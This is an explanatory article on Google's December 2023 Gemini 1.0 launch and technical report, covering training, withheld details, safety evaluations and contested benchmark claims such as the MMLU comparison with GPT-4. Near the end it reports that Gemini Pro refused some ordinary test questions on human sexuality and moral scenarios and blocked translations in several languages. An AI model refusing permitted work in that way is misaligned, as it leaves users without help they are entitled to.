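# The Gemini 1.0 launch and technical report of December 2023

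## What Google released on 6 December 2023

Gemini 1.0 is a family of AI models that Google announced on 6 December 2023. It has three sizes: Ultra, the largest; Pro, a mid-sized model for general use; and Nano, which runs on a phone. In *Introducing Gemini*, Pichai and Hassabis (2023) presented it as the most capable model Google had built. Sundar Pichai runs Google and its parent company Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. They described Gemini as "natively multimodal", meaning that Google trained it from the start on text, images, audio and video together instead of joining separately trained parts. Google published a technical report the same day, the Gemini Team's *Gemini* (2023), referred to here as the December report to distinguish it from the longer revision that Google released later.

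Google announced a good deal more than people could use that day. It put Pro into its chatbot, Bard, and Nano into one model of phone. Ultra had produced most of the results Google advertised, but the public could not try it until February 2024.

### Terms

A language model is a program that predicts how text continues, and it writes sentences, answers or computer code by doing this repeatedly. Before the model processes text, software cuts it into units called tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones. Images and sound can become tokens too. Gemini 1.0 could take in 32,768 tokens at once.

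Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of its size. Nano has two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters. Google did not disclose the figures for Pro and Ultra. Liedtke and O'Brien (2023) report in *Google's Gemini AI launches to the public* that the company declined to give a parameter count at the press conference.

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict its data. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Google's post-training of Gemini included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred.

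A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that developers use to compare models. The score depends on how the tester prompts the model. In a 5-shot test, the prompt contains five solved examples before the real question. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, which often helps on problems with several steps. So two scores on the same benchmark may come from quite different tests.

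### How Google came to the launch

OpenAI, which had heavy backing from Microsoft, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune (2023) wrote that the chatbot's success had reportedly set off a "code red" at Google, where people saw it as a threat to the search engine. Pichai announced Bard on 6 February 2023. Bard ran on LaMDA, an existing Google language model, and opened in March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4, which became the model that competitors tried to match.

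Google had two leading AI research groups at the time: the Brain team inside Google Research, and DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014 and left largely independent. In March 2023 the technology news site The Information reported that the two had joined forces on a secret project called Gemini, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*. Each group had wanted to build its own competitor to GPT-4, but that would have taken enormous computing power, so they had "little choice but to work together", according to a source relayed by The Decoder. Even Jeff Dean, the head of Brain, was writing code for Gemini.

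The formal merger followed on 20 April. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) told staff that the combined unit would reach general AI faster. In *Google DeepMind*, a companion note published by Pichai and Hassabis, Pichai made Dean chief scientist and said his first project would be "a series of powerful, multimodal AI models". Alba and Love (2023), reporting for Bloomberg, described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind.

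Google first mentioned Gemini publicly on 10 May 2023, at its developer conference, Google I/O, though the press had known the name for about two months. In its summary of the event, Google (2023) said the model was still in training and would come in various sizes after fine-tuning and safety tests. That day Google also moved Bard from LaMDA to PaLM 2, which Gemini Pro would replace in December.

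Victor then reported, in *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI*, that Google's representatives had told some cloud customers to expect Gemini by November but were now telling them to expect it in the first quarter of 2024. Choy (2023) repeated the report for Bloomberg on 17 November, in *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI to 1Q 2024*, and wrote that a Google spokesperson had declined to comment on "rumors or speculation". The large model caused the delay, but The Decoder's *Google delays cloud rollout of its GPT-4 competitor Gemini* noted that outside testers had had smaller versions for months.

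A second report appeared days before the launch. According to Li's summary in *Google delays Gemini launch from next week to January*, Google had planned events for politicians and policymakers in California, New York and Washington, but Pichai had postponed them until January because the model "didn't reliably handle some non-English queries". On 4 December The Information added that Google now planned a virtual preview, perhaps that same week.

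All of this rests on unnamed sources, but the launch bears out a fair amount of it. The largest model slipped into 2024. The phased release might explain the reports of postponement, as SiliconANGLE's *Google debuts first Gemini generative AI model* (2023) suggested that day. The explanation about languages is harder to judge. Bard's upgrade was in English only, but a week later Google offered developers a version of Pro that supported 38 languages. The trouble may have been mainly with Ultra, or Google may have counted languages as supported even if Pro handled them poorly.

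### Who could use which model

The table gives the position in December 2023.

| Size | Google's stated purpose | Who could use it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra | Highly complex tasks | Selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts | Early tests; wider release due "early next year" |
| Pro | A wide range of tasks, at lower cost and with less delay | Users of Bard, in English | 6 December |
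| Pro | As above | Developers and businesses | 13 December |
| Nano | Tasks on the device itself | Owners of a Pixel 8 Pro | 6 December |

Google gave Bard a version of Gemini Pro tuned for the chatbot. *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* (Hsiao, 2023) said it was available in more than 170 countries and territories and took only text prompts at first. City AM's *Google releases new AI model Gemini* reported that the upgrade would not reach Britain or the rest of Europe until regulators approved it. Google was in talks with the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, and hoped for a British release in 2024, the article added. But Britain got the upgrade before the end of December, according to The Star's *Google expands its rollout of Gemini upgrade to AI chatbot Bard* (2023).

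Hsiao compared Pro with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which it beat on six of eight benchmarks. She did not name the other two. The December report has scores for both models on exactly eight text benchmarks, and Pro trails narrowly on two: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems (32.6% against 34.1%), and HellaSwag, a test of common sense (84.7% against 85.5%). GPT-3.5 was more than a year old, and TechCrunch thought the upgrade looked more like catching up than overtaking. Hsiao also wrote that outside raters in blind tests preferred Bard to the leading free chatbots, but she named no rivals and gave no figures.

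On the Pixel 8 Pro, Nano summarised recordings in the Recorder app. It also began to suggest replies in Google's keyboard, though only as a developer preview, starting with WhatsApp. According to Rakowski (2023), in *Pixel 8 Pro*, running the model on the phone lets the features work without a network connection and makes sensitive data less likely to leave the device. Android developers could sign up for an early preview of Nano for their own apps.

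Developers got Pro on 13 December through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to the model. Google offered it free for up to 60 requests a minute in more than 180 countries and territories, according to *It's time for developers and enterprises to build with Gemini Pro* (Banks and Gokturk, 2023). In the free tier of Google AI Studio, the web tool for developers, trained reviewers might see developers' inputs and outputs after Google had disconnected them from the developers' accounts. Businesses could use Pro through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. Vertex AI also offered Ultra, but only as a private preview for selected customers, as TechRepublic's *Google Adds Gemini Pro API to AI Studio and Vertex AI* reported.

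Google had emphasized Gemini's multimodal abilities, but these first products offered few of them. The December report describes models that take in text, images, audio and video and can produce images as well as text. Both Bard with Pro and the developers' version of Pro took text and returned text. A separate version, Gemini Pro Vision, accepted images but returned only text. Nobody outside Google's circle of testers could check in December whether joint training on video and sound had produced the benefits the company described.

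### Results from a model the public could not try

The announcement focused on Ultra. Pichai and Hassabis wrote that it exceeded the best previous results on 30 of 32 benchmarks and was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their charts compared Ultra with GPT-4, but Bard was then running on Pro, a weaker model. On the MATH benchmark, Ultra scored 53.2%, close to GPT-4's 52.9% and about 20 points above Pro.

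Ultra set 25 of the 30 records that the December report credits to it, and Pro set the other five. Those five cover all the speech recognition and speech translation benchmarks in the count. The report's audio section has results only for Pro and Nano, and it notes that Google had not yet evaluated Ultra on audio.

ITPro's *Now you can try out Google Gemini Pro for yourself* pointed out that GPT-4 had been on the market since March, while Gemini Ultra, the model Google said could beat it, would not arrive until the following year. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* found the models hard to compare without having used them, and took Pro to be the counterpart of GPT-3.5, which left Ultra to compete with OpenAI's best model. According to SiliconANGLE, Google's executives readily discussed beating GPT-3.5 at the press briefing but were "less forthcoming" about GPT-4. Their reticence is odd,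 because the charts in Google's announcement openly compare Gemini with GPT-4.

In December 2023 the evidence for Ultra's results came from Google. The model was unreleased, so outsiders generally had no way to repeat the tests, though the results could still have been real.

### What Google promised on safety

Pichai and Hassabis wrote that Google was holding Ultra back to complete "extensive trust and safety checks", including red-teaming by outside parties, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Google was also refining the model with more fine-tuning and human feedback. It then planned to open Ultra to developers and businesses, and to the public through Bard Advanced, a new version of its chatbot. The reports of delay suggest that Ultra was also unfinished, which is compatible with the safety explanation because further tuning can improve both quality and safety.

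Hassabis claimed that Gemini as a whole had undergone the most comprehensive safety evaluations of any Google AI model to date, including tests for bias and toxicity. One tool he named was Real Toxicity Prompts, a set of 100,000 prompts of varying toxicity that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI had collected from the web. Google used it during training to find where the model's output broke company policy. It had also built classifiers, separate programs that identify content such as violence or negative stereotypes, and combined them with filters. Hassabis listed factuality among the problems still open. Eli Collins, a vice-president at Google DeepMind, told Liedtke and O'Brien that Gemini was Google's best model for factuality, but that factuality remained "an unsolved research problem".

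Hassabis wrote in the announcement that Google had "conducted novel research into potential risk areas like cyber-offense, persuasion and autonomy", which go beyond offensive or false content. These terms usually refer to a model's capacity to help attack computer systems, manipulate people's beliefs, and pursue tasks without human direction. The harm from these capacities could grow as models become more capable, even if every answer seems inoffensive. Hassabis did not explain what the research consisted of, which size of Gemini it covered or what it found. The main text of the December report mentions continuing tests for dangerous capabilities "such as potential biohazards, persuasion, and cybersecurity", but gives no results and does not mention autonomy.

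Pro was already in public use. The announcement does not separately describe the checks that Pro had passed, but the December report gives some safety figures for it. One of them comes from a comparison in which human raters preferred Pro to PaLM 2 for safety 68.5% of the time. Hassabis wrote that further details of the work on toxicity were "coming soon" and that outside experts were stress-testing the models. In a footnote to the December report, Google promised to add more detail before Ultra became generally available.

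## What the report said about building the models, and what it left out

The December version of *Gemini* has about three pages on how Google built the models, followed by a much longer section on test results. Google explained in some detail how it kept a very large training run going, but gave almost no numbers for the models themselves or the training data.

### One sequence for text, images, video and sound

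The Gemini 1.0 models are Transformer decoders, the design used in most large language models. A decoder turns each token of its input into a list of numbers and passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines the numbers at one position with those at earlier positions, so that the numbers for the word "it", for instance, can include information about the noun it stands for. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

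Attention needs more memory as a sequence gets longer, because the chips must store intermediate results for every earlier token. Each layer contains several attention units that run in parallel, and normally each unit stores its own set of results. The December report mentions multi-query attention, a variant that needs less memory because the units share a single set. In Google's own test, Ultra retrieved a value placed at the start of a full 32,768-token sequence with 98% accuracy.

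The models are multimodal because a single sequence can hold images and audio as well as text. A user can put a chart between two paragraphs, or a spoken question after a photograph. In one of Google's examples, a cook asks aloud about an omelette and adds photographs of the pan, and the model answers in writing that the eggs are still runny.

Gemini takes in video as a series of still frames. For its video tests, Google took 16 equally spaced frames from each clip. In a one-minute clip, that is about one frame every four seconds, and the model receives nothing in between. Gemini can take in images at different resolutions, so it can use more computation on those with fine detail.

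Gemini can also output images as discrete tokens. Google cited two earlier systems for this method, OpenAI's first DALL-E and its own Parti. In those systems, one program turns a picture into a grid of code numbers from a fixed list, the main model learns to predict the numbers much as it would predict words, and a decoder converts them back into pixels. The December report gives only examples of Gemini's own image output, including a blog post about a dog's trip to New York with matching pictures, and no benchmark for it.

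### How native the models were

Google wrote that Gemini's image encoding drew on three of its earlier models, Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI, but that Gemini was "multimodal from the beginning". DeepMind built Flamingo, published in 2022, from a trained vision model and a language model trained without images. It froze the parameters of both and trained new layers to connect them. Gemini's pre-training instead combined text and images from the start.

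The term "natively multimodal" fits Gemini's handling of sound less well. Gemini receives audio as features, which are lists of numbers that summarise short stretches of sound, produced by Google's Universal Speech Model. According to Google, this preserves nuances that are lost when software first transcribes the speech. But it also means that a separately developed model processes the sound before Gemini does. The December report does not specify whether Google continued training that model together with Gemini, and it describes the image encoder too briefly to show whether Google trained it from scratch. "Natively multimodal" seems a fair name for the main network, but it is unclear whether it fits the whole system.

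It is also unclear whether training on text, images, audio and video together made the models better. Google called it an open question whether a jointly trained model could be strong in every domain, even compared with specialised systems, and answered yes because Gemini had set records across all of them. The records are evidence for that answer, but they do not isolate the effect of joint training, because Gemini also differed from its rivals in size, data and computing power. Isolating that effect would have required training two models on the same budget, one jointly and one by connecting separately trained parts, and the December report contains no such experiment.

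Google did make a controlled comparison for one small part of the data. On FLEURS, a speech recognition benchmark, Pro had an error rate of 7.6% after training on the benchmark's own training set, and 15.8% without it. The revised report adds a comparison for images and text, but only at the post-training stage. A version of Pro fine-tuned on both did about as well on text tasks as a version fine-tuned on text alone.

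### Training across several data centres

Google trained Ultra on a large fleet of its own TPUv4 AI chips in more than one data centre. It groups these chips in pods of 4,096. Inside a pod, optical switches connect cubes of 64 chips and can rearrange the connections in about ten seconds. Google kept a few cubes in each pod free as standbys and to allow for maintenance.

Google split the training work in two ways. Within each pod, it divided the model among the chips, since the model was too large for any one of them. Between pods, it divided the data, so each pod trained its own copy of the model on different examples. The pods then combined their results, and every copy made the same update before the next step began. This method, called synchronous training, keeps the copies identical, but one broken chip can hold up the whole run.

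With that many chips, failures are routine, because doubling the number of chips roughly halves the average time between failures. In December Google attributed the failures to "external factors such as cosmic rays", but it dropped that phrase from the revised report.

Engineers usually save a model's parameters to storage at intervals during training, so that after a failure they can reload the last saved version and repeat the work done since. Google found this too slow at Ultra's scale, so it kept spare copies of the model's state in working memory. When hardware failed, the system recovered directly from an intact copy.

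Google measured the benefit as goodput, the share of a training job's elapsed time spent on useful new steps. It reported that goodput on its largest job rose from 85% to 97%. At the higher rate, work that would have taken 100 days takes about 88. The December report doesn't make clear whether the 85% comes from an earlier model, such as PaLM 2, or from an earlier stage of work on Gemini.

Occasionally a chip returns a wrong result without any sign of a fault, which engineers call silent data corruption. In synchronous training the error can spread to every copy of the model, so spare copies do not protect against it. Google expected this to affect training every week or two. It made the whole system deterministic, so that the same step with the same input always gave exactly the same result. If a repeat came out differently, a chip had miscalculated, and engineers could track it down. Google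 also scanned idle machines for faulty chips.

Google completed pre-training of the smaller Pro model in "a matter of weeks" with a fraction of the resources used for Ultra. It made Nano by distillation, training a small model to imitate the output of a larger one, and then stored each parameter in four bits. The parameters of Nano's two versions therefore take up about 0.9 and 1.6 gigabytes, small enough for a phone.

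### What Google withheld

Google described the contents of its pre-training data in a single sentence, as web documents, books, code, images, audio and video. The rest of the data chapter covers its methods. Google filtered the data for quality with hand-written rules and trained classifiers, and removed harmful content and the test questions from its own benchmarks. It chose the proportions of each kind of data by experimenting on smaller models, and gave more weight to "domain-relevant data" towards the end of training. It built its list of tokens from a large sample of the whole dataset. Google reported that this splits text in non-Latin scripts into fewer tokens, which makes training and using the models faster.

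| Subject | What Google disclosed | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.8 and 3.25 billion for the two Nano versions | Pro and Ultra |
| Hardware | Types of chip, size of a pod | Number of chips |
| Computing power | Pro took weeks and a fraction of Ultra's resources | Totals for any model, length of Ultra's run |
| Amount of data | How Google chose it | Number of tokens |
| Sources of data | Broad categories | Names of websites, collections or suppliers |
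| Mixture | How Google chose it | Proportions |

The revised report repeats these chapters almost word for word and fills none of the gaps.

Google may have withheld size, computing power and token count together because any one of them would help to reveal the others. It set the number of tokens for its largest models by a method that DeepMind researchers had published in 2022, usually called Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. The common rule of thumb from that work is about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A text model with N parameters would then need about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations, so anyone who knew either the size or the computing power could estimate the other. The ratio may differ for a model that also learns from images and sound. Google trained its smaller models on far more tokens than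 the rule suggests, because a small model with extra training needs less computing power to run than a large one of the same quality.

One chart in the December report seems to offer a way to estimate the undisclosed sizes of Pro and Ultra. It compares all four models on six groups of tasks, with Pro's score set to 1. The larger Nano has nearly twice the parameters of the smaller. By eye, and averaged over the six groups, the gap in score between the larger Nano and Pro is about twice the gap between the two Nanos. If every doubling in size adds the same amount to the score, this suggests that Pro is two doublings larger than the larger Nano, at about 13 billion parameters. The gap between Pro and Ultra is worth about one more doubling, which would give Ultra about 26 billion.

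These figures are almost certainly wrong. By the rule of thumb above, a model with 26 billion parameters needs about 8 × 10²² operations. Google combined pods from several data centres, so it used at least two pods, or about 8,000 chips. At half their top speed, those chips could finish training in about a day, but Google planned for hardware errors that came every week or two, which suggests a much longer run.

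The error comes from the assumption about doublings. Google distilled the Nano models from larger ones and trained them for unusually long, so they score better than their size would suggest. Scores also flatten out as they approach 100%. The method is unstable too. With Google's separate table of Nano results, it gives Pro about 6 billion parameters based on the MATH benchmark alone, but about 50 billion based on MBPP, a set of programming tasks.

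### Whether Google should have disclosed more

Saying little about the data was defensible. Google found its data mixture through costly experiments and wrote that data quality was "critical" to a good model. Publishing the mixture would have helped every competitor, including any that took less care over safety. People who think AI development is already moving too fast have reason to welcome the secrecy.

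The training data also affect what the benchmark scores mean, as Google's own results show. Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. After another hundred steps of fine-tuning on website extracts corresponding to the benchmark's training set, it scored 96.0%, though with one solved example in the prompt instead of ten. Google concluded that benchmark results are "susceptible to the pretraining dataset composition". Readers who don't know that composition cannot judge how much it affected the other scores, and they have to trust that Google filtered out the test questions properly. Writers and photographers have a different complaint, since they cannot find out whether Google used their work.

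Google could have met much of this criticism while withholding the details most useful to competitors, which were the exact proportions of the data and the filtering methods. A list of sources, or an outside check for test questions in the data, would have been more useful to readers. The safety argument is weaker for size and computing power, because nobody could work out how to build the model from those totals, so withholding them mostly protected Google's commercial position.

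### The safety chapter

The safety chapter of the December report mostly describes procedure. Google first assessed possible harms in areas including child safety, cybersecurity and biological risk, and wrote policies for the models' behaviour. It then tested the models against those policies in three kinds of evaluation.

The Gemini team ran development evaluations during training to improve the models. A group outside the team ran assurance evaluations at important milestones. It kept the questions secret from the developers and gave them only general findings, so that they could not tune the models to the tests. Partners outside Google ran external evaluations, using tests they designed themselves, and reported to Google DeepMind from time to time. Google did not name these partners. Its own specialists also red-teamed the models, and an internal council set targets for some policy areas,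 such as child safety, but Google did not publish the targets.

The report gives more detail about post-training. Google listed about 20 types of harm, from hate speech to medical advice, and collected prompts likely to provoke them, some from staff and some from language models. To produce better answers in bulk, it had a language model revise responses and choose between them according to versions of Google's content policy, an approach loosely adapted from Anthropic's Constitutional AI. The system that scored Gemini's answers during reinforcement learning rated helpfulness, factuality and safety separately, then combined the scores in a weighted sum. Google also balanced refusals against helpful answers in that system's training data, because a model that refuses everything is safe but useless. Google wrote that the method dealt with most of the harmful text it had found in Pro, with no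 perceptible loss of helpfulness, but gave no figures for this.

The report gave figures for factuality, comparing the final Gemini Pro with a version that was instruction-tuned without the special work on facts. Neither version could search the web or use other tools.

| Test | Without factuality work | Final Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate answers to factual questions | 7.9% | 3.4% |
| Answers properly attributed to a source in the prompt | 40.2% | 59.7% |
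| Correct hedging when a question has no answer | 0% | 69.3% |

Human annotators checked the answers in the first two tests. The drop in inaccurate answers is well outside the margin of error, so the training very probably had an effect. How much it helped users is harder to judge, because Google used its own unpublished questions, tested no rival model, and left out how often Pro hedged on questions it could have answered. A model can reduce its errors just by hedging more.

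There are no such figures for Ultra. Google added results from its dangerous-capability tests only in the revised report. It also prepared model cards, short documents that record a model's performance and risks, but in December it described them as internal documentation.

### The author list

The December report lists about 840 authors: 36 sub-team leads, 412 core contributors, 387 contributors and four people in overall charge. The count is approximate because a few names appear twice and some run together. Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu were the program leads, responsible for organisation, and Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals were the technical leads. Google defined a core contributor as someone with "significant impact throughout the project" and a contributor as someone partially involved.

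Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, is in the middle of the list of core contributors, without special mention. Pichai appears only in the acknowledgements.

Google wrote that contributions within each role were equal and that names were listed in random order, but the order was not entirely random. The first six people listed as core contributors are George, Enrique, Maxim, Iain, Nikolay and Ivo, whose initials spell GEMINI. The initials of the first six people listed as contributors spell it too. The leads appear by sub-team, starting with text and vision.

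The revised report lists roughly 1,300 names, largely because Google added the people who worked on the chatbot. Most of those named are there because they built the models or the products. Google thanked nine people for leading the preparation of the text.

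## The reported results and the first outside checks

Google's most prominent result was Ultra's 90.04% on MMLU, which it presented as the first score above that of human experts. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark, which has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, such as practice questions for medical licensing exams. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%.

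### How Ultra reached 90% on MMLU

Ultra scored 83.7% in the usual 5-shot test. Google reached 90.04% with a new method that it called uncertainty-routed chain of thought. The model works through each question 32 times, writing out its reasoning, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. If enough attempts agree, their answer counts. Otherwise, the method uses the greedy answer, which the model gives without reasoning by always picking the most likely next token.

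Let k be the number of attempts, m the most common answer, n the number of attempts that reached it, g the greedy answer and t the threshold for agreement. Then:

answer = m if n/k > t, otherwise g

Suppose the threshold is 60%. On one question, 22 of the 32 attempts end in B, seven in C and three in D. B has 69% of the votes, so the answer is B. On another question, 14 attempts end in A, 11 in C, five in B and two in D. A leads with only 44%, so the final answer is the greedy one, even if it is C.

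Google chose a threshold for each model using MMLU's validation questions, which are separate from the test questions, but did not publish the actual values. An appendix to the December version of *Gemini* compares the method with simpler ones, and the main results table also gives 5-shot scores.

| Method | Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5-shot | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Greedy answer | 84.0% | 84.2% |
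| Majority of 32 reasoning samples | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 samples | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra is ahead only in the last row. Routing raised its score five points above plain majority voting, a net gain of about 700 correct answers. Ultra's greedy answers must therefore have been right far more often than its majority answers on questions where its attempts disagreed. GPT-4 gained nothing from routing, and Google did not explain why the two models differed.

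The threshold probably doesn't account for Ultra's gain, because it is a single number that Google fitted on 1,540 separate questions, and GPT-4 had its own. The effect of choosing this method is harder to assess, because Google developed it while working on Ultra and may have tried others that it did not report. The method also takes a lot of compute, since it needs 32 reasoned attempts and sometimes a greedy answer as well. Most people ask a chatbot a question once, so the first two rows are a better guide for them.

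### The dispute over the comparison

Google's web page for Gemini compared Ultra's 90.0%, obtained with the routed method, with GPT-4's 86.4%, from OpenAI's 5-shot test. Google noted in a footnote that the prompting techniques differed, but did not give results there for both models using the same technique. Ultra led by 2.7 points when both models used routing and trailed by 2.7 when both used 5-shot prompts.

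Critics noticed this within days, and one told Analytics India Magazine that Google had "invented a different methodology" to claim a win and that Ultra came out ahead only with uncertainty routing. The second point is correct, as the table shows. Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's two technical leads, replied that the technical report had the like-for-like figures, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?*.

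Dean was right about that, which matters because the critics were using Google's own numbers. But Google put the fair comparison where a careful reader would find it and kept quoting the more flattering one. The main text of the December report gives 86.4% as the previous best result, directly after Ultra's 90.04%, and the revised version of *Gemini* keeps the passage.

Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, responded with its own prompting method, Medprompt, which combines the answers from several calls to the model. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reported that GPT-4 scored 89.1% on MMLU with Medprompt using five calls, and 89.56% using 20. Microsoft then added simpler prompts and a rule for choosing between the two kinds of answer, much as Google had done, and reached 90.10%. That beat Ultra by 0.06 percentage points, or about eight questions.

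Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* criticised both Google and Microsoft. Microsoft had no access to Ultra and could not try its prompting method on it, so nobody knew what Ultra would have scored with that method. Still, Microsoft's result is good evidence that prompting alone can add several points on MMLU.

Microsoft also published GPT-4 scores above Ultra's on other benchmarks, including 68.4% against 53.2% on MATH and 87.8% against 74.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), read Microsoft's code and found no special prompts behind these scores. Microsoft had used GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model. Google's HumanEval figure for GPT-4 was OpenAI's original one, and its MATH figure of 52.9% probably came from an older version too. So when Google announced Ultra, OpenAI already had a stronger model than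 the one in Google's charts.

### The human expert figure

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% that Google called human expert performance on MMLU from the corresponding exams; nobody took the whole test to produce it. Where they could, they used the 95th-percentile score, which beats 95% of the people who take that exam. For the US medical licensing exams, this was about 87%. Where they had no such data, they made what they called "an educated guess", and they did not state how many of the 57 subjects they had guessed.

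Ultra's lead over this estimate was 0.24 points, or about 34 of the test's 14,079 questions. Even if the estimate were exact, the lead would be too small to mean much. The standard error of a score p on N questions is √(p(1 − p)/N), or 0.25 points here, so a different set of similar questions could easily have put Ultra below 89.8%. The error in the human figure is probably larger, since a few poor guesses could shift it by a point or more.

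The comparison also depends on the definition of an expert. The estimate combines the performance of strong candidates in different fields, such as medicine and law, and no single person could match it in every subject. People without special training, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. Ultra would almost certainly have outscored any one person across the 57 subjects, but the evidence does not establish that it had overtaken specialists in their own fields.

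### Thirty records out of 32

Google's other headline claim was that Ultra had set records on 30 of 32 benchmarks: ten of the 12 for text, and all 20 for images, video and speech. It did not name the two exceptions, but they appear to be HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and WikiLingua, which tests summarising in several languages. Ultra scored 87.8% on HellaSwag, against 95.3% for GPT-4, and 48.9 on WikiLingua, against 50.4 for PaLM 2, Google's previous model.

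Four of the 30 records depend on generous counting.

| Benchmark | Gemini | Comparison | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI2D, science diagrams | 79.5% | 81.4% (PaLI-X) | The older model did better after fine-tuning for the task |
| VQAv2, questions about photographs | 77.8% | 86.1% (PaLI-X) | As above |
| VATEX ZH, video captions in Chinese | 51.3 | None | Google listed no earlier result to beat |
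| FLEURS, speech recognition | 7.6% errors | 11.8% errors (Universal Speech Model) | Gemini made 15.8% errors without the benchmark's training data |

Google reasonably argued that the comparison was uneven for the first two, because its PaLI-X model was fine-tuned for each task while Ultra attempted them without any special training. Ultra also beat a fine-tuned system on TextVQA, a test of reading text in photographs. But "state of the art" normally means the best result by any system, and Ultra did not hold these records in that sense.

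Pro's result on FLEURS, one of its five speech records, is a weaker case. Google acknowledged that training on FLEURS had helped Pro, but said that Pro still beat OpenAI's Whisper, which had an error rate of 17.6%, without it. Google did not mention that Pro would have lost to Google's older Universal Speech Model without that training.

Without these four, Gemini would still have 26 records out of 32, but the count doesn't show the margins. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, Ultra beat GPT-4 by half a point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it won by 94.4% to 92.0%. Google wrote that both models had used the same prompting technique on GSM8K, but its table lists a majority vote over 32 samples for Ultra and 5-shot chain of thought with extra fine-tuning for GPT-4.

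Majority voting also widened Ultra's lead on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. Google reported 62.4% for Ultra, using the majority answer from 32 attempts, and 56.8% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. With one attempt each, Ultra scored 59.4%, which reduced its lead from 5.6 points to 2.6. Ultra led in five of the six disciplines with voting, but GPT-4V led in business and science when both models gave single answers. Google's web page advertised the 59.4% score, which made its comparison fairer than the research paper's.

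### Contamination

A benchmark measures ability only if the model hasn't already learned the answers. Language models train on huge amounts of web text, and many test questions, or the pages they come from, are on the web. Google filtered its test questions out of the training data and checked for leaks after training. It found what it called minor issues and decided not to report results on some benchmarks, such as LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The appendix still lists LAMBADA among the tasks used to compare the Gemini sizes with one another.

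HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sentence that best continues a short passage. Google fine-tuned Ultra and Pro on web extracts corresponding to the benchmark's training set, then tested them on the separate validation set. Ultra's score rose from 87.8% to 96.0%, and Pro's rose from 84.7% to 89.6%. Training on material similar to the test questions was therefore enough to raise the scores, even without the questions themselves.

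The switch from ten solved examples to one probably made the second test harder. GPT-4 scored 95.3% with ten examples in OpenAI's test and 92.3% with one in Google's. The extra training may therefore have raised Ultra's score by more than the eight points Google found.

The retrained Ultra beat GPT-4 when each model was given one example. Google deserves credit for publishing the lower score and explaining the problem instead of reporting the win as another record. The experiment also raises the possibility that GPT-4's high score came partly from similar web pages, though Google had no way to check. It is hard to see why Google treated FLEURS differently, counting a record that depended on the benchmark's own training set.

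Google recommended newer or unpublished tests as a safer guide, and named three. On all of them Ultra was only slightly ahead of GPT-4:

| Test | Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| WMT23, translation | 74.4 | 73.8 |
| 150 questions from American mathematics competitions, 2022 and 2023 | 32% | 30% |
| Natural2Code, programming tasks written by Google | 74.9% | 73.9% |

Ultra and GPT-4 were three questions apart on the mathematics test. On HumanEval, which had been public for years, Ultra led OpenAI's original figure for GPT-4 by 7.4 points. Leaked data might partly explain why Ultra's lead differed between HumanEval and Natural2Code. A change in GPT-4 might also explain it, because Google ran the Natural2Code comparison itself in November 2023, after OpenAI had published its HumanEval figure. On the tests least exposed to contamination, Ultra and GPT-4 were about equal at handling text.

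### The first outside test of Pro

Outsiders could test Pro once Google offered it to developers. In *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities*, Akter and colleagues (2023), from Carnegie Mellon University and the company BerriAI, compared it with OpenAI's models on ten datasets covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, translation, programming and web tasks. They found Pro slightly less accurate on every task than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and they published their code.

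The researchers ran the tests between 11 and 15 December and sent every model the same prompts. On 5-shot MMLU, Pro scored 65.2% and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 67.8%, whereas Google had reported Pro ahead of GPT-3.5, 71.8% to 70%. When the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, Pro's score fell to 60.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose to 70.1%. The first version of the paper had given Pro 64.1% on the 5-shot test, and a VentureBeat article, reposted as AIPressRoom's *Google Gemini is not even as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2023), gives further details from that version.

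Some of Pro's errors had little to do with knowledge. It chose answer D too often, which Akter and colleagues took as a sign that Google had not trained it much on multiple-choice questions. It also refused some questions on safety grounds, particularly in human sexuality and moral scenarios, and they marked refusals as wrong. In translation, Pro beat both GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo in eight of 20 languages, but it often blocked its answers in about ten languages. It also made mistakes in arithmetic with long numbers.

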